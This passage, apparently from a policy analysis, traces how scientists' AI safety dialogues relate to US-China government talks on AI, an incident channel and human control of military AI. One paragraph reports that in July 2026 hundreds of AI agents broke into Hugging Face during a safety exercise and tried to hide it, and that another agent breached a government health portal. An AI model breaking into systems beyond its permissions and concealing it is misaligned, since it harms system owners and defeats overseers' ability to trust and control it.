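The third row depends on the translation. In English, CnAISDA proposed to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic risks. The Chinese text proposes to give early warning of such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. A threshold commits someone to measuring a model against a limit, whereas a warning could be given in a speech without any measurement. The English text that foreign readers see is therefore closer to the Venice statement than the Chinese text that Chinese officials would read.

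Xi's call for human control of AI may not have come from the scientists' dialogues. He said in Washington that people must ensure that "the development of AI is always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's science ministry had published almost the same words in 2021, in ethical norms drawn up by the advisory body that Xue Lan chaired. The Ditchley group asked for "sufficient human control" two years after that. If the idea did pass through the dialogues, Chinese participants may have introduced it.

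The match on emergencies is closer in time. In September 2024, the Venice group asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies. Seven months later the Politburo, the party's top leadership, called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". But the party's July 2024 decision had already placed AI among dangers to public safety such as pandemics and cyberattacks. The Beijing group had taken its red lines to senior officials four months before that decision, but the official explanation of the decision refers to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, which have little to do with the red lines.

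Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI at the World AI Conference in July 2026, but sharing this language does not necessarily mean sharing a goal. Kimmel points out that such words can refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology from foreigners. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi also urged countries to take advantage of open-source AI. Three months earlier, the London signatories had warned that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

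Chinese companies adopted a Western safety practice through another route. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI developers promised to write safety frameworks with thresholds for action. Zhipu was initially the only Chinese company to sign, two months after its chief executive had signed the Beijing statement. 01.AI, whose founder had heard the scientists present their red lines in Beijing, signed later, as did MiniMax. These links suggest that the dialogues may have influenced the companies, but a Chinese industry alliance then wrote its own commitments and persuaded 17 companies to sign, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The alliance, which is guided by the industry ministry, reached companies that had no signatories to any IDAIS statement.

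American policy has moved further from what the scientists asked for. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which kept many of the institute's functions. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which seems to include the international bodies the Venice group wanted. These public positions don't rule out a technical agency adopting a scientist's idea without a president mentioning it.

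### The official talks

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Official discussion of AI risks then stopped for about two years.

During Trump's visit to China on 13–15 May 2026, the two presidents agreed to resume government talks on AI by setting up a dialogue. Treasury Secretary Bessent said it would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks, or by about 10 July. The Chinese announcement did not describe the dialogue's scope. In September, officials had still not met about AI.

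They did so in New York on 20 September, when Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng during trade talks. The official Chinese report, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI, at the end. Economic officials therefore run the official talks on both sides. They can arrange a meeting of testers, but they are unlikely to discuss how to build a test.

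At the Washington summit later that week, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ slightly. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026". The American text also called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text kept the usual term.

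Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that to set up such a channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the system. He suggested that the existing AI safety institutions could provide the staff. Staff on each side would have to understand the other's descriptions of how a model had failed, which could give American and Chinese specialists a regular reason to talk.

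On 10 November, Bessent addressed safety methods more directly. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". If testers from each country explained their procedures, the official talks would reach step 3 of the scale, but "best practices" could also mean only a short, general presentation on the importance of testing.

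Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account refers to keeping AI under human control but mentions no limits on military systems. The Americans haven't explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation.

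Press reports describe what the presidents discussed in Shenzhen, but it is unclear whether officials also held the AI exchange that both governments had promised for November, or whether they discussed testing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What prompted the talks

The London statement of April 2026 concentrated on criminals and other non-state actors, and a month later Bessent gave non-state actors as the reason for the new dialogue. The scientists may have influenced the officials, but the two groups could also have reached the same subject separately, because both had just seen a striking demonstration of what the newest models could do. On the day Trump arrived in China, a Chinese foreign-policy think tank published an essay that pointed to Anthropic's Mythos model. Non-state actors were also politically the easiest subject to agree on.

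The AI incidents of summer 2026 came too late to explain the May announcement, but they are a much better explanation for the incident channel. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. By September, an official proposing a way to report such events didn't need a scientist to explain why it might be useful.

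Experts had already proposed the idea. In 2024 the Venice group wanted national authorities to agree on reporting incidents, and in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, both Xiao and Cai asked for ways to communicate about them. The incidents explain why governments acted when they did, while the experts may have helped make this particular response seem natural. Even that is uncertain, because the two militaries already had a crisis line and diplomats are familiar with hotlines. Any credit might belong to the talks between Xiao's institute and Brookings rather than to IDAIS.

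The official talks may help the scientists more than the scientists helped the talks. Chan told the Brookings audience that even if the first talks are limited, "that kind of green light from the top in China" matters. A Chinese researcher who needs permission to explain a safety test to Americans would have a much easier case to make if the two governments had already agreed to exchange testing practices.
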